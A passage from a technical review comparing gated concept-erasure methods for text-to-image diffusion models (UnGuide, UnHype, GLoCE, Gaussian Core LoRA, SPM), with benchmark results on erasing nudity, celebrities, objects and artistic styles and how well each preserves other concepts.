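The program computes Δ(c) for the prompt c and Δ(∅) for the empty prompt. If Δ(c) is larger, it treats c as a prompt about the target. The training objective doesn't guarantee that the empty prompt will fall between the target and everything else, but it did in the paper's experiments.

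The margin can be small. With a cat eraser, ten denoising steps and 30 random starts, one run gave average differences of 3.72 for the cat prompt, 3.36 for the empty prompt and 2.34 for a ship prompt. In 12 runs with a single start, across four denoising depths, the cat prompt fell below the empty prompt four times and the ship prompt rose above the empty prompt three times. With five starts, the cat prompt fell below the empty prompt in two of 12 runs. With ten or more starts, the three prompts were in the right order in all 24 runs.

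That reliability takes time. Polowczyk and colleagues report that ten starts of ten steps take 9.8 seconds, and that the 30 starts of 25 steps used in the object experiments take 69 seconds. After the check, each denoising step needs predictions from two models instead of one. They call the overhead minimal because commercial services often make several pictures for a prompt anyway, and the program can finish the partly denoised ones. This holds for a service that offers ten pictures at a time, but less so for one that makes a single picture.

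They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by erasing ten everyday classes, one per model, and using CLIP to classify 200 pictures for each prompt. On average, CLIP recognised the erased class in 6.54% of pictures, or 7.67% when the prompt used a synonym, and it recognised the other nine classes in 98.65%. All three averages are slightly better than MACE's. Birds were the weakest case, at 16.03%. Only the averages can be usefully compared with MACE's, because the tables give MACE identical figures for automobiles and dogs, for birds and frogs, and for cats and horses.

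For nudity, the eraser left 31 exposed body parts on the I2P prompts, compared with 743 for the original model and 111 for MACE. For prompts the check classed as harmless, w was set to 1 here, which gives exactly the original model's prediction. On everyday captions, the CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their captions, fell from 31.34 for the original model to 29.61. It should not have fallen if the check had classed all of these captions as harmless, so either the check misjudged a good number of them or some other setting differed between the two runs.

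### Generating the eraser from the prompt

UnHype replaces the trial runs with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. It takes CLIP's embedding of the prompt, a single vector of 768 numbers that summarises the whole text, and outputs a complete LoRA for the image model. The size of the generated weights sets the strength, so there is no separate strength number like the SPM's γ or UnGuide's w. For a harmless prompt, the weights should be near zero.

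A hypernetwork can be trained on many concepts, each paired with a finished eraser, as HyperErase does with a collection of ESD erasers. This requires first training and storing an eraser for every concept. To avoid this, Wójcik and colleagues used Hypernet Fields, a technique that teaches the hypernetwork how an eraser's training would proceed instead of where it would end.

Suppose that a developer trained one LoRA for one concept in the usual way. The weights would start at θ₀, with no effect on the model, and each training step would move them a little in the direction that reduces the erasing loss. After S steps, the developer would have a finished eraser θ_S. The hypernetwork H takes the step number s as a second input, and H(c, s) is supposed to give the weights that a LoRA for concept c would have after s steps. At each round of training, the program picks a target concept and a random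 step. It asks the hypernetwork for the weights at s and at s + 1, and compares the difference with the step that ordinary training would take from there:

L_remove = ‖ [H(c, s + 1) − H(c, s)] + η ∇L_task ‖²

L_task is UnGuide's erasing loss, ∇L_task is its gradient with respect to the LoRA weights, and η is the size of a training step. The hypernetwork's training loss is zero when its step equals −η∇L_task, the step gradient descent would take. The program can calculate this gradient during training, so it never needs a finished eraser as an example. However, each round checks only one step, and small errors can add up along the path to θ_S.

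A second loss deals with concepts that should survive:

L_retain = ‖H(c_retain, s) − H(c_retain, 0)‖²

For these concepts, the weights should stay at their starting values throughout training. The total loss is a weighted sum of the removal and retention losses. The balance between them mattered little in a test with ten erased objects. A classifier recognised the erased object in 3% to 5% of pictures at removal-to-retention ratios from 1:2 to 20:1.

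To make a picture, the program runs the hypernetwork once, at the final step S, and loads the resulting LoRA before denoising begins. In Stable Diffusion, it applies the LoRA only to the prediction for the prompt and uses the untouched model for the empty-prompt prediction, which removes one source of collateral change. FLUX.1-dev doesn't compute the two predictions separately, so the LoRA affects the whole process. A picture took 2.69 seconds on an A100, compared with 2.66 for a fixed LoRA and 2.54 for the plain model, so the gate itself adds very little time.

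#### How well it separates concepts

Wójcik and colleagues repeated the MACE test with a single hypernetwork, using a hundred celebrities to erase and a hundred to keep. The detector recognised the erased celebrities in 0.46% of pictures, about a dozen out of 2,500, and the retained ones in 86.35%. For MACE, the figures were 3.52% and 81.81%. Training took about two and a half hours on one RTX 4090 graphics card, and they state that erasing a hundred concepts takes no longer than erasing one. ESD needed 41 minutes for a single concept, so the hypernetwork saves time only when the list is long.

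For nudity, the number of body parts detected on I2P fell from 743 to 8 with Stable Diffusion 1.4, while the CLIP score on everyday captions barely changed (31.43, compared with 31.34 for the original). With FLUX.1-dev, the number fell from 605 to 32, compared with 199 for EraseAnything, the competitor with the best CLIP score on that model.

UnHype's results for single objects are less decisive. The paper reports three classes and leaves its forerunner, UnGuide, out of the table, although both papers combine the same three percentages into one score. UnGuide's own figures are higher for airplanes (97.85 against 94.59) and ships (96.73 against 94.44), and lower for birds (88.33 against 92.52). UnHype's advantage over UnGuide on this test is therefore speed, not accuracy. Part of UnHype's synonym test for airplanes also doesn't show whether the eraser works on new words, because the training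 list included "jet", "plane" and "aircraft", which the paper gives as its example of test synonyms.

A harder test asks whether the hypernetwork can erase two members of a family and spare three others. The five families are dogs, cats, fruits, boats and balls. On average, an image classifier recognised the erased classes in 9.0% of pictures and the retained ones in 83.3%, the best balance of the nine methods compared. The average hides some large losses:

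| Class that should survive | Original model, % | UnHype, % |
|---|---|---|
| Chesapeake Bay retriever | 93.3 | 16.0 |
| Egyptian cat | 95.0 | 46.5 |
| Rugby ball | 92.5 | 50.5 |
| German shepherd | 78.3 | 100.0 |

The Chesapeake Bay retriever was erased along with the two target dogs, which were also retrievers. A hypernetwork's output changes smoothly with its input, so a prompt whose embedding is close to a target's gets much of the target's eraser. The last row is also odd, because with eraser weights near zero, German shepherds should have scored the same as in the original model. The original model's figures come from another paper, so the two sets of pictures may not be strictly comparable.

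The surrogate also affects how far the damage spreads. Replacing surrogates such as "a sports ball" with an empty prompt made related pictures match their prompts less well for all ten objects tested, and the erased prompts produced noisy textures. In the cat family, "cat" was a bad surrogate because the eraser then affected every breed, so the surrogate used was "animal". ESD and the main SPM experiments use an empty surrogate, but these results suggest that a gated eraser, at least, does better with a chosen one.

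### Erasing one part of a picture

A gate that works on the prompt can only apply erasure to the whole image. If the prompt is "Anne Hathaway and Keanu Reeves in an official photo" and only Hathaway is to be erased, UnHype generates one LoRA for the entire image, and nothing confines its effect to her half. Lyu and colleagues' gate has the same limitation.

Lee, Lim and Chun (2025), in *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, move the gate from the prompt into the picture. Their method, GLoCE, adds a small module after layers of the image model. At each location in the picture, such a layer produces a vector x, and the module replaces it with

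f(x) = (1 − s(x)) · x + s(x) · (Px + b)

When the gate s(x) is 0, the vector passes through unchanged. When it is 1, the erased version Px + b takes its place. The gate is

s(x) = σ( α · ( ‖Vᵀ(x − β)‖² − γ ) )

where σ is the sigmoid function. To erase a celebrity, β is the average vector from pictures of "a celebrity", and V is the main direction in which pictures of the target differ from that average. The squared term therefore measures how much of what is distinctive about Hathaway a location contains. The threshold γ comes from similar celebrities who should survive. It lies a little above the highest readings that their faces produce, so the gate opens only for a stronger reading than theirs. With the authors' settings, α is so large that the gate is practically an on-off switch.

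This fixes two weaknesses in the SPM's detector. The threshold prevents a partial resemblance to the target from causing partial erasure, and the square prevents a negative reading from reversing the correction.

The erased version comes from a formula as well:

P = η · V_map V_mapᵀ (I − V_tar V_tarᵀ)

b = η μ_map − P μ_tar

The bracket removes the main directions in which pictures of the target vary (16 for celebrities). The matrices in front keep only the part along two directions typical of the replacement concept. μ_tar and μ_map are the average vectors for the target and the replacement, so with η = 1 the average target vector becomes the average replacement vector. A larger η exaggerates the replacement.

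The modules need no training. The program generates three pictures for each concept, records the vectors, and calculates the matrices. Lee and colleagues needed two minutes per celebrity on an A6000 graphics card, and each module adds about 0.011% to the model's parameters. The gates run at every location as the picture forms, with no check before generation. If an operator loads modules for several concepts, only the one whose gate responds most strongly acts on a given location.

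The main test used prompts that name two celebrities, one to erase and one to keep. Lee and colleagues erased 50 celebrities and generated pictures from 600 such prompts, all of which had produced two clearly recognisable people in the original model.

| Method | Erased celebrity recognised, % (lower is better) | Other celebrity recognised, % (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GLoCE | 1.17 | 95.17 |
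| GLoCE without the gate | 0.67 | 74.83 |
| MACE | 9.50 | 81.83 |
| UCE | 0.00 | 20.67 |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 17.17 | 13.17 |

The second row is the clearest measurement in any of these papers of what a gate contributes. Removing the gate made erasure slightly more thorough, but the other person in the picture became unrecognisable about five times as often. The constant τ₁, which sets how far the threshold lies above the similar celebrities, allows an intermediate choice. Doubling τ₁ from 2.5 to 5 raised recognition of the other celebrity to 97.83%, and of the erased one to 6.50%. Lowering it to 0.5 cut recognition of the other celebrity to 80.17% and didn't improve erasure. The choice of replacement also mattered, as the detector still recognised the erased celebrities in 9.67% of pictures when the replacement was "a person" instead of three dissimilar celebrities.

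The advantage is smaller on Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model with a different design. After GLoCE erased Barack Obama from that model, the detector still recognised him in 9.64% of pictures with two people, and recognised his companion in 75.90%. ESD removed Obama more thoroughly, with the detector recognising him in 2.41% of pictures, but it recognised his companion in only 2.47%.

For nudity, GLoCE left 8 detected body parts on I2P, the same number as UnHype. This result depends on exaggerating the replacement, "black modest clothes", with η = 5. At η = 1 the number was 77, still below MACE's 111. According to the GLoCE paper, the stronger setting makes pictures follow their prompts less closely.

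### Several clusters within one concept

"Violence" covers street fights, battlefields and injuries, and a single correction may not suit them all. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Core LoRA*, argue that one LoRA trained on such a broad concept learns an average of several corrections. It misses difficult cases at low strength and damages harmless related concepts at high strength. Their method keeps one shared adapter but reshapes it for each prompt.

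A program first assembles 1,000 unsafe prompts for the concept from templates. The text encoder turns each prompt into vectors, and the program averages these and compresses the result into a shorter vector z. It then fits a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the prompts as a few overlapping clusters, each with its own centre and spread. The best number of clusters by a statistical criterion was three for hate and harassment, five for violence, and four for each of the other groups.

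For a new prompt, the program calculates the squared distance d_k from z to the centre of each cluster, measured in units of that cluster's spread. Each cluster has a boundary τ_k, set so that 90% or 95% of its own training prompts fall inside. The gate depends on whichever cluster is relatively nearest:

r = min over k of d_k / τ_k

g = σ((1 − r) / 0.2)

The gate closes quickly around the boundary: g is 0.92 at r = 0.5, 0.5 at the boundary (r = 1), and 0.08 at r = 1.5. Because r compares squared distances, a prompt at r = 1.5 is only 22% further from the centre than the boundary is. Some of the target's own training prompts fall outside the boundary, where g is below 0.5.

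The change to each weight matrix is

ΔW = g · B C A

A and B are the usual thin LoRA matrices, shared by all prompts. The core C is a small square matrix between them, 8 by 8 for the unsafe concepts. An ordinary LoRA has the identity matrix there, so each of the adapter's eight input directions connects to one output direction. In this method, a small network uses the prompt's degree of membership in each cluster to generate a C that mixes these connections differently for each prompt and layer.

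The mixing is limited because C equals the identity plus a correction whose overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most 0.5. The 8 by 8 identity has a size of about 2.83 by the same measure, so no prompt can change the core by more than about 18%, and most of the erasure must still come from the part that all prompts share.

The degrees of membership can't replace the gate because they always add up to one, so even a prompt about gardening gets assigned to the nearest kind of violence, however far away that is.

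The adapter's training data pairs each unsafe prompt with a safe version, written by a language model, that keeps the rest of the scene. Training uses two losses. The first makes the edited model's prediction for the unsafe prompt match the frozen model's prediction for the safe one. The second, with half the weight, keeps the edited model's predictions for the safe prompts unchanged.

#### What the reshaping achieves

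Gong and colleagues trained a separate Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapter for each of seven groups of I2P prompts. They generated 400 pictures per group and counted those that the Q16 classifier labeled unsafe. The last two columns are for everyday captions.

| Method | Unsafe pictures, average of seven groups, % | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.1 | – | 28.6 |
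| MACE | 6.1 | 38.5 | 23.8 |
| Prototype-Guided | 5.0 | 26.5 | 25.7 |
| Gaussian Core LoRA | 4.6 | 22.6 | 27.4 |

The paper's abstract reports 7.95% fewer unsafe pictures than the best competitor, Prototype-Guided, but this is a relative figure. The absolute difference is 0.4 percentage points, or about 11 pictures out of 2,800, and Prototype-Guided did better in three of the seven groups. The gain in how well the edited model draws everything else is more convincing.

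A test of the method's parts supports the claim about clusters. For violence, a standard LoRA left 15.3% of pictures unsafe, and the full method left 5.5%. For sexual content, which is less varied by the paper's measure, the figures were 4.8% and 0.0%. When each violent prompt was assigned to a single cluster, instead of to several in proportion, 9.5% of pictures were unsafe.

Gong and colleagues didn't test the method without its gate, so it is unclear how much of the good preservation comes from the gate and how much from the second loss. When they widened the gate's boundary for violence to cover all the training prompts instead of 90%, unsafe pictures fell from 6.8% to 5.5%, but the CLIP score on everyday captions also fell, from 27.9 to 25.3. Within this range, the gate's width therefore matters more for harmless prompts than for unsafe ones.

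### When the gate gets a prompt wrong

Each method has a different way of recognising its target, but all of them depend on recognising it.

| Method | What the program examines | Extra work for each prompt | If the gate misses the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | Words of the prompt and their similarity to the concept's name | One comparison per concept | The eraser runs at reduced strength |
| UnGuide | How much the eraser changes the model's predictions | Ten to 30 partial runs | The original model draws the concept, or exaggerates it |
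| UnHype | One CLIP vector for the prompt | One pass through a small network | The generated weights are close to zero |
| GLoCE | Image features at each location | A small calculation in each edited layer, at every step | That part of the picture stays as it was |
| Gaussian Core LoRA | Averaged text features of the prompt | Distances to three to five clusters, and a new core for each layer | The update shrinks towards zero |

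Gong and colleagues express this dependence in a formula. Let C* be the ideal core for a prompt, and let Y be 1 if the prompt really belongs to the target concept and 0 if it doesn't. The error in the gated core is then

gC − YC* = g(C − C*) + (g − Y)C*

The first term is the error in the shape of the correction, and the second is the gate's error. When the gate completely misses a target prompt, Y is 1 and g is 0, so the first term disappears and the second equals −C*. The whole correction is then missing, and training the adapter better can't make up for that.

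UnGuide's object setting can strengthen the concept it is meant to erase. If the check wrongly classes a cat prompt as harmless, w is 2, and the idealised prediction is m + 4d instead of the original m + d, which pushes the picture towards the cat. Setting w to 1 for harmless prompts, as UnGuide does for nudity, avoids this.

The gate can also open on harmless prompts and alter their pictures. Wójcik and colleagues show that their nudity eraser changes pictures of nude lipstick, a nude-coloured dress, a naked mole rat and a medical textbook illustration. They attribute this to the gate responding partly to individual words, not only to the meaning of the whole prompt. They show two pictures per prompt and don't count how often this happens. An operator would want to know how often a gate opens on ordinary requests and how often it stays shut on the ones that matter, but all four papers mainly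 report the finished pictures, where a mistake by the gate looks the same as a weak eraser.

#### Tests with unusual prompts

Unusual wording is the obvious test for a gate, since a prompt may produce the target without resembling the prompts the developers had in mind. Three of the four papers report results on Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk, two published tests that use such prompts. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the unwanted content came back, next to each paper's figures for MACE, which has no gate.

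| New method | Ring-A-Bell: new method | Ring-A-Bell: MACE | UnlearnDiffAtk: new method | UnlearnDiffAtk: MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnHype | 1.05 | 5.26 | 0.00 | 41.93 |
| GLoCE | 0.00 | 4.26 | 39.44 | 66.90 |
| Gaussian Core LoRA | 2.0 | 12.5 | 10.0 | 11.0 |

In all three papers, the gated method did better than MACE on both tests, so a gate doesn't necessarily make an eraser easier to bypass. But MACE's result on UnlearnDiffAtk ranges from 11% to 67% across the papers. They used different prompts and classifiers, so a reader can't conclude from the table that UnHype is safer than GLoCE.

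With GLoCE, unwanted content came back in 31% of attempts on one further test and in none on another. With Gaussian Core LoRA, it came back in 14.5% of attempts on a third test, and in between 10% and 19% across all three of its tests on SDXL and FLUX. Gong and colleagues show mathematically that small changes in a prompt's position produce only small changes in the core, but add that this doesn't guarantee protection against large changes.

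UnHype's perfect score on UnlearnDiffAtk comes from 95 prompts. Wójcik and colleagues attribute it to the summary vector, which small changes in wording don't shift far. This is a reasonable explanation for prompts that stay close to the target, but it doesn't cover prompts whose summary vector lies elsewhere, for which the retention loss trains the network to do nothing. The developers also ran all of these tests on their own methods.

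### Who runs the gate

A gate only works if the person running the model runs the gate's code. All four methods leave the original weights intact and add something that this person can leave out. All four papers begin by dismissing filters and other controls at generation time as too easy to get around, though their own methods share this weakness. Lee and colleagues write that people can defeat such controls "by simply disabling those safeguards", and Gong and colleagues list "module disabling" among the controls' weaknesses.

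The ease of removing an adapter matters less if the operator keeps the model on its own servers, as Civitai did with its SPMs, because users then send only prompts and can't remove anything. The operator can also adjust the gate without retraining, for example by raising GLoCE's threshold after complaints about damaged pictures.

An operator who releases the model as a single checkpoint loses prompt-by-prompt erasure. UnGuide needs two models side by side. GLoCE's gate depends on the image being generated, so no fixed matrix can reproduce it. With UnHype, an operator could run the hypernetwork once on the word "nudity" and save the result as an ordinary LoRA, ready to fuse. But that LoRA would act on every prompt, just like the fixed update the hypernetwork was meant to replace.

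An operator with a reliable gate could more simply refuse any prompt that triggers it, but erasing has some advantages. Someone who asks for a photo of two actors still gets a photo with one of them in it. If the gate mistakes "naked mole rat" for a request for nudity, the user gets a slightly odd picture instead of an error message. A region-based gate can also catch nudity that nobody asked for, which no check of the prompt's wording can do reliably. It is hard to judge how much these advantages are worth, because none of the four papers compares its method with refusing the prompts that its gate recognises.

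## Whether an adapter erases as thoroughly as retrained weights

An adapter changes far less of a model than retraining does. To erase parachutes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, ESD retrains 816 million weights, while an SPM adapter has only 1.7 million (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*). The adapter leaves more of the concept behind than retraining does when erasing cartoon characters, but its size doesn't seem to be the main reason.

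### The Snoopy comparison

Lyu and colleagues erased Snoopy with an SPM and with three methods that retrain the model's weights. Each figure comes from 800 pictures.

| Method | Snoopy CLIP score (lower is better) | Snoopy CLIP error rate, % (higher is better) | Mickey FID (lower is better) | Dog FID (lower is better) | Legislator FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No eraser | 74.43 | 0.62 | – | – | – |
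| ESD | 44.50 | 77.62 | 129.07 | 45.94 | 55.18 |
| Concept Ablation | 59.81 | 5.50 | 110.85 | 96.36 | 55.74 |
| Selective Amnesia | 64.59 | 0.25 | 53.64 | 75.72 | 47.42 |
| SPM | 55.48 | 20.12 | 28.39 | 10.11 | 7.40 |

CLIP matched 639 of the SPM's 800 pictures to "Snoopy" rather than to the empty prompt, compared with 179 for ESD. But ESD also damaged pictures of Mickey, which it wasn't meant to erase. CLIP matched 45% of them to the empty prompt, compared with 2.5% for the original model and 2.9% for the SPM.

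Retraining doesn't guarantee thorough erasure either. Concept Ablation and Selective Amnesia removed less of Snoopy than the SPM did and changed the other concepts more. Their error rates may not be comparable with the SPM's, because both methods redirect Snoopy to "dog" instead of an empty prompt. But their CLIP scores, which don't depend on that choice, are also worse.

Lyu and colleagues consider the SPM's erasure sufficient, citing sample pictures in which Snoopy is gone and the rest of the scene is intact. As with Mickey, preserved backgrounds may explain part of the low error rate. They also observe that ESD's backgrounds become emptier as it erases more characters, which would improve its score on this measure.

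However, their appendix defends the CLIP score and error rate as "reliable evidence of the efficacy of the erasure". It is hard to justify relying on the two measures there but setting them aside when the SPM does badly. The SPM also changed pictures of Snoopy himself less than any other method did, with an FID of 108.60, which again suggests weaker erasure. ESD changed Mickey's pictures more than that as a side effect.

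A stronger training target narrows the gap, but even at η = 10 the SPM's error rate is only about half of ESD's.

### Styles and nudity

SPMs do better on artistic styles. Lyu and colleagues generated 400 pictures per artist and compared the CLIP scores. The last two columns show FIDs averaged over the four other artists in the test.

| Erased artist | CLIP score, original model | CLIP score, ESD | CLIP score, SPM | Other artists' FID, ESD | Other artists' FID, SPM |
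|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 74.01 | 50.64 | 51.80 | 100.8 | 53.6 |
| Picasso | 70.16 | 57.45 | 49.22 | 97.0 | 55.5 |
| Rembrandt | 71.57 | 34.48 | 32.69 | 94.8 | 52.1 |

By this measure, the SPM matches ESD on Van Gogh, beats it on the other two, and does about half as much damage to other artists. The double strength recommended for styles probably helps. An eraser trained at η = 1 is trained to predict ε(∅) − d, where d is the change that the artist's name makes to the original model's prediction. If the output shifts in proportion to the strength, doubling the strength gives ε(∅) − 3d, the same target as training at η = 3.

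The SPM for nudity is stronger still. It cut the number of exposed body parts detected on I2P by 85.3%, close to the 85% for MACE and 83% for ESD reported in the MACE paper, though the counts come from separate tests. It needed longer training, η = 3 and double strength. By the same estimate, the prediction becomes ε(∅) − 7d. Lyu and colleagues write that the result still falls short of what they would expect from a safe image service.

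### Whether rank is the limit

If one direction per layer were too few, a higher rank should erase more. Lyu and colleagues trained Mickey erasers at four ranks:

| Rank | Mickey CLIP score (lower is better) | Mickey CLIP error rate, % (higher is better) | Snoopy FID (lower is better) | Legislator FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.04 | 13.50 | 31.28 | 10.67 |
| 2 | 61.96 | 15.25 | 32.08 | 11.94 |
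| 4 | 62.70 | 14.88 | 31.21 | 10.69 |
| 8 | 62.01 | 16.62 | 32.04 | 10.99 |

Increasing the rank eightfold raised the error rate by three percentage points, with no steady trend across the ranks in between. This test alone doesn't rule out rank as the limiting factor, because all four erasers used the anchoring loss and the gate, which might constrain a larger adapter just as much.

In the component test on Mickey, a rank-1 eraser without anchoring or the gate reached an error rate of 78.88% and a CLIP score of 45.68. The closest figures for ESD, from a model with both Snoopy and Mickey erased, are 83.12% and 44.23. The unprotected adapter also damaged an unrelated concept, the legislator, about as much as ESD did, with an FID of 60.61 compared with 55.18 when ESD erased Snoopy.

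A rank-1 adapter trained only to erase therefore has much the same strengths and weaknesses as ESD. The SPM's weaker erasure of characters comes mainly from the parts that protect other concepts. The adapter is also less limited than "rank 1" suggests. Li and colleagues count 160 linear layers on which an SPM acts, so it makes many small corrections at each denoising step.

A low rank even helped for sliders. Gandikota and colleagues trained an age slider with and without the low-rank limit and compared the results on 2,500 images.

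| Version | Change in CLIP score (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | Images with changed race or gender, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low rank | 3.93 | 0.06 | 10 |
| No rank limit | 3.18 | 0.23 | 19 |

The unrestricted slider made a weaker edit than the low-rank one and disturbed the pictures almost four times as much. The proposed explanation is that a low-rank adapter has to isolate the few directions that matter for age, while an unrestricted one can also change clothes and backgrounds. But ageing a face is a narrow, gradual edit, so this result provides little evidence about whether a low-rank adapter can remove a whole category of content.

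### Why broad concepts may need more

Mickey looks much the same in every picture, so one correction may be enough for him. Violence has no such common appearance. Gong and colleagues, whose Gaussian Core LoRA reshapes its update for each prompt, give a mathematical argument that a fixed update must compromise. Let C*(z) be the best correction for a prompt z, and suppose that the cost of using a different correction C is the squared distance between them. The best fixed correction is then the average of all the C*(z), and the cost that remains is their variance:

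E‖C* − E[C*]‖² = (variation within clusters) + (variation between cluster averages)

Suppose street fights need a correction of 1 and battlefields need 3. A fixed adapter would use 2 and be wrong by 1 on both. An adapter that detects the cluster could remove that error.

They checked whether real prompts differ in this way by comparing the directions in which training on each prompt would push the adapter's weights. For violence, the average cosine similarity between prompts was 0.21 within clusters and 0.06 between clusters. For sexual content, the figures were 0.24 and 0.12. Prompts in the same cluster agree more, but 0.21 is low, so the clusters capture only part of the variety.

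For each concept, the table shows how many of 400 pictures the Q16 classifier still labelled unsafe. The core is the small matrix between the two LoRA matrices.

| Version | Sexual content, % | Violence, % |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | 4.8 | 15.3 |
| Core chosen by the single nearest cluster | 2.3 | 9.5 |
| Core that rescales directions but can't mix them | 1.3 | 7.3 |
| Full method | 0.0 | 5.5 |

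Extra capacity helped erase violence, but not Mickey. Raising the rank of the core's adjustable part from 2 to 4 to 6 reduced unsafe pictures from 8.3% to 6.4% to 5.5%, but worsened the FID on everyday captions from 20.9 to 23.2. Going from three clusters to five reduced unsafe pictures from 7.8% to 5.5%, and seven clusters did not reduce them further.

These results show that a standard LoRA does worse on violence, but they don't show that its fixed update is the cause. A LoRA's matrices are fixed, but they multiply vectors that depend on the prompt, so its effect varies with the prompt. With enough rank, it could use some directions for street fights and others for battlefields, but the component test didn't include standard LoRAs of higher rank.

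Gong and colleagues' main comparison also raises doubts about the explanation. The version of ESD that retrains only cross-attention uses the same weights for every prompt, yet it left 6.8% of the violent pictures unsafe, less than half the standard LoRA's rate. For sexual content, ESD did worse, leaving 16.0% unsafe compared with the LoRA's 4.8%. A fixed edit without a rank limit can evidently handle violence fairly well. The standard LoRA may have had too low a rank, or its training may have been too gentle.

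The rank results are easier to reconcile when grouped by kind of concept. One direction per layer is enough to erase a character, and the protective training determines how much of the character remains. For a gradual attribute such as age, a low rank makes the edit more precise. Broad categories seem to benefit from more capacity or from an update that adapts to the prompt, but nobody has yet tested the two separately.

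### Tests by other teams

Later tests rely less on CLIP. *UnlearnCanvas* (2024) describes a benchmark built from photographs of 20 kinds of object, each redrawn in 60 artistic styles. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these pictures and trained a classifier to recognise the styles and objects. Because the styles are so consistent, the classifier identified them correctly in 98% of generated pictures. A classifier trained on real paintings was correct for only about 57% of pictures from another version of Stable Diffusion. The researchers then erased one style or object at a time from their fine-tuned model.

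Li and colleagues tested six concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a fish). For each concept, they used 200 prompts that had produced it in all five trial pictures. The table combines the two tests and gives the percentage of pictures in which the detector did not find the erased concept, so higher is better.

| Method | How it changes the model | *UnlearnCanvas*, styles | *UnlearnCanvas*, objects | Li and colleagues, six concepts |
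|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Retrained weights | 98.58 | 92.15 | 86.00 |
| SalUn | Retrained weights | 86.26 | 86.91 | 86.67 |
| Forget-Me-Not | Retrained weights | 88.48 | 45.64 | 44.58 |
| Concept Ablation | Retrained weights | 60.82 | 46.67 | – |
| UCE | Weights from a formula | 98.40 | 94.31 | 68.67 |
| MACE | Adapters fused into the weights | 54.69 | 67.65 | – |
| SPM | Separate adapter | 60.94 | 71.25 | 60.08 |
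| CPE | Small added gates | – | – | 82.42 |

The MACE figures come from a later run of the benchmark, reported in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026). The original model scored 14.17 in the last column because it sometimes failed to draw the concept even with nothing erased.

In *UnlearnCanvas*, a classifier trained for the task still detected the erased style in 39% of the SPM's pictures and the erased object in 29%, compared with 1% and 8% for ESD. This supports reading the SPM's Snoopy scores as a sign of less thorough erasure rather than only an artefact of CLIP.

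When the target was an object, the SPM preserved other concepts much better than ESD did. The classifier recognised 90.79% of the other objects and 81.65% of the styles with the SPM, compared with 55.78% and 44.23% with ESD. But when the target was a style, ESD preserved objects better, with 93.96% recognised compared with 84.33% for the SPM.

SalUn, which retrains only the weights that matter most to the target, does reasonably well at both erasing the target and preserving other concepts. After erasing an object, it kept 96.35% of the other objects and 99.59% of the styles recognisable. No adapter in the benchmark came close to that combination.

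MACE's results suggest that removability doesn't make an adapter weak. MACE fuses its LoRAs into the model, yet it erased slightly less than the removable SPM. In the MACE paper, CLIP recognised erased objects in 8.49% of pictures, compared with 32% in this benchmark. One possible reason for the gap is that the benchmark's model had just been trained further on the concepts MACE had to remove.

Two papers from 2026 also report weak scores for the SPM, but they give exactly the same figures as the original benchmark, so they add no new evidence about it. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* lists the SPM among the methods that leave erasure incomplete. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* places it well below that paper's best method, which removes 94.02% of objects.

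The test by Li and colleagues adds evidence, although they were promoting their own method. Their results for individual concepts also show that small added modules can erase thoroughly.

| Concept | Original model | ESD | SPM | CPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 25.0 | 68.5 | 47.0 | 82.0 |
| Van Gogh's style | 0.0 | 90.0 | 53.5 | 13.0 |
| Church | 1.5 | 73.0 | 23.0 | 99.5 |
| Garbage truck | 3.0 | 100.0 | 81.0 | 100.0 |
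| Parachute | 23.5 | 90.0 | 73.0 | 100.0 |
| Tench | 32.0 | 94.5 | 83.0 | 100.0 |

CPE adds gates to the attention layers, with only about 80,000 parameters in total. It erased churches, parachutes and tench more thoroughly than ESD, and garbage trucks equally well. Its pictures matched everyday captions as well as the original model's did (a CLIP score of 25.82, against 25.75). But it almost completely failed to erase Van Gogh, and an average over all six concepts obscures the gap between that failure and its success on objects.

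In Li and colleagues' test, the SPM cut the share of pictures with detected nudity from 75% to 53%, a reduction of 29%, which is much smaller than the 85.3% that Lyu and colleagues report. Unlike Lyu and colleagues, they chose prompts that reliably produce nudity, counted pictures instead of body parts, and treated exposed feet, bellies and armpits as nudity. An SPM run at ordinary strength would also do worse than one at double strength.

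The two tests also give different results for Van Gogh. The SPM is almost level with ESD on Lyu and colleagues' CLIP scores, but the classifier detected no trace of his style in 53.5% of the SPM's pictures, compared with 90% of ESD's. The classifier counts a style as present if it appears anywhere in the top ten predictions, so even a faint trace can count. Even so, the gap shows that similar average scores don't prove similar rates of removal.

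Fused adapters can erase one concept more thoroughly than retrained weights do and another much less thoroughly. MACE, for example, looks better on nudity than on styles and objects. In Lee, Kim and Hwang's test on I2P, it left nudity in 1.19% of pictures, compared with 3.78% for ESD and 17.80% for the original model. It also did more harm to pictures made from everyday captions, lowering their CLIP score from 0.315 to 0.293, compared with 0.313 for ESD.

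### SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX

Most of this evidence comes from the first Stable Diffusion series. Lyu and colleagues also trained SPMs for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. They conclude from sample pictures that their findings carry over, but give no success rates for those models. Gong and colleagues tested Gaussian Core LoRA on SDXL and FLUX, but report rates only for prompts designed to get around erasure.

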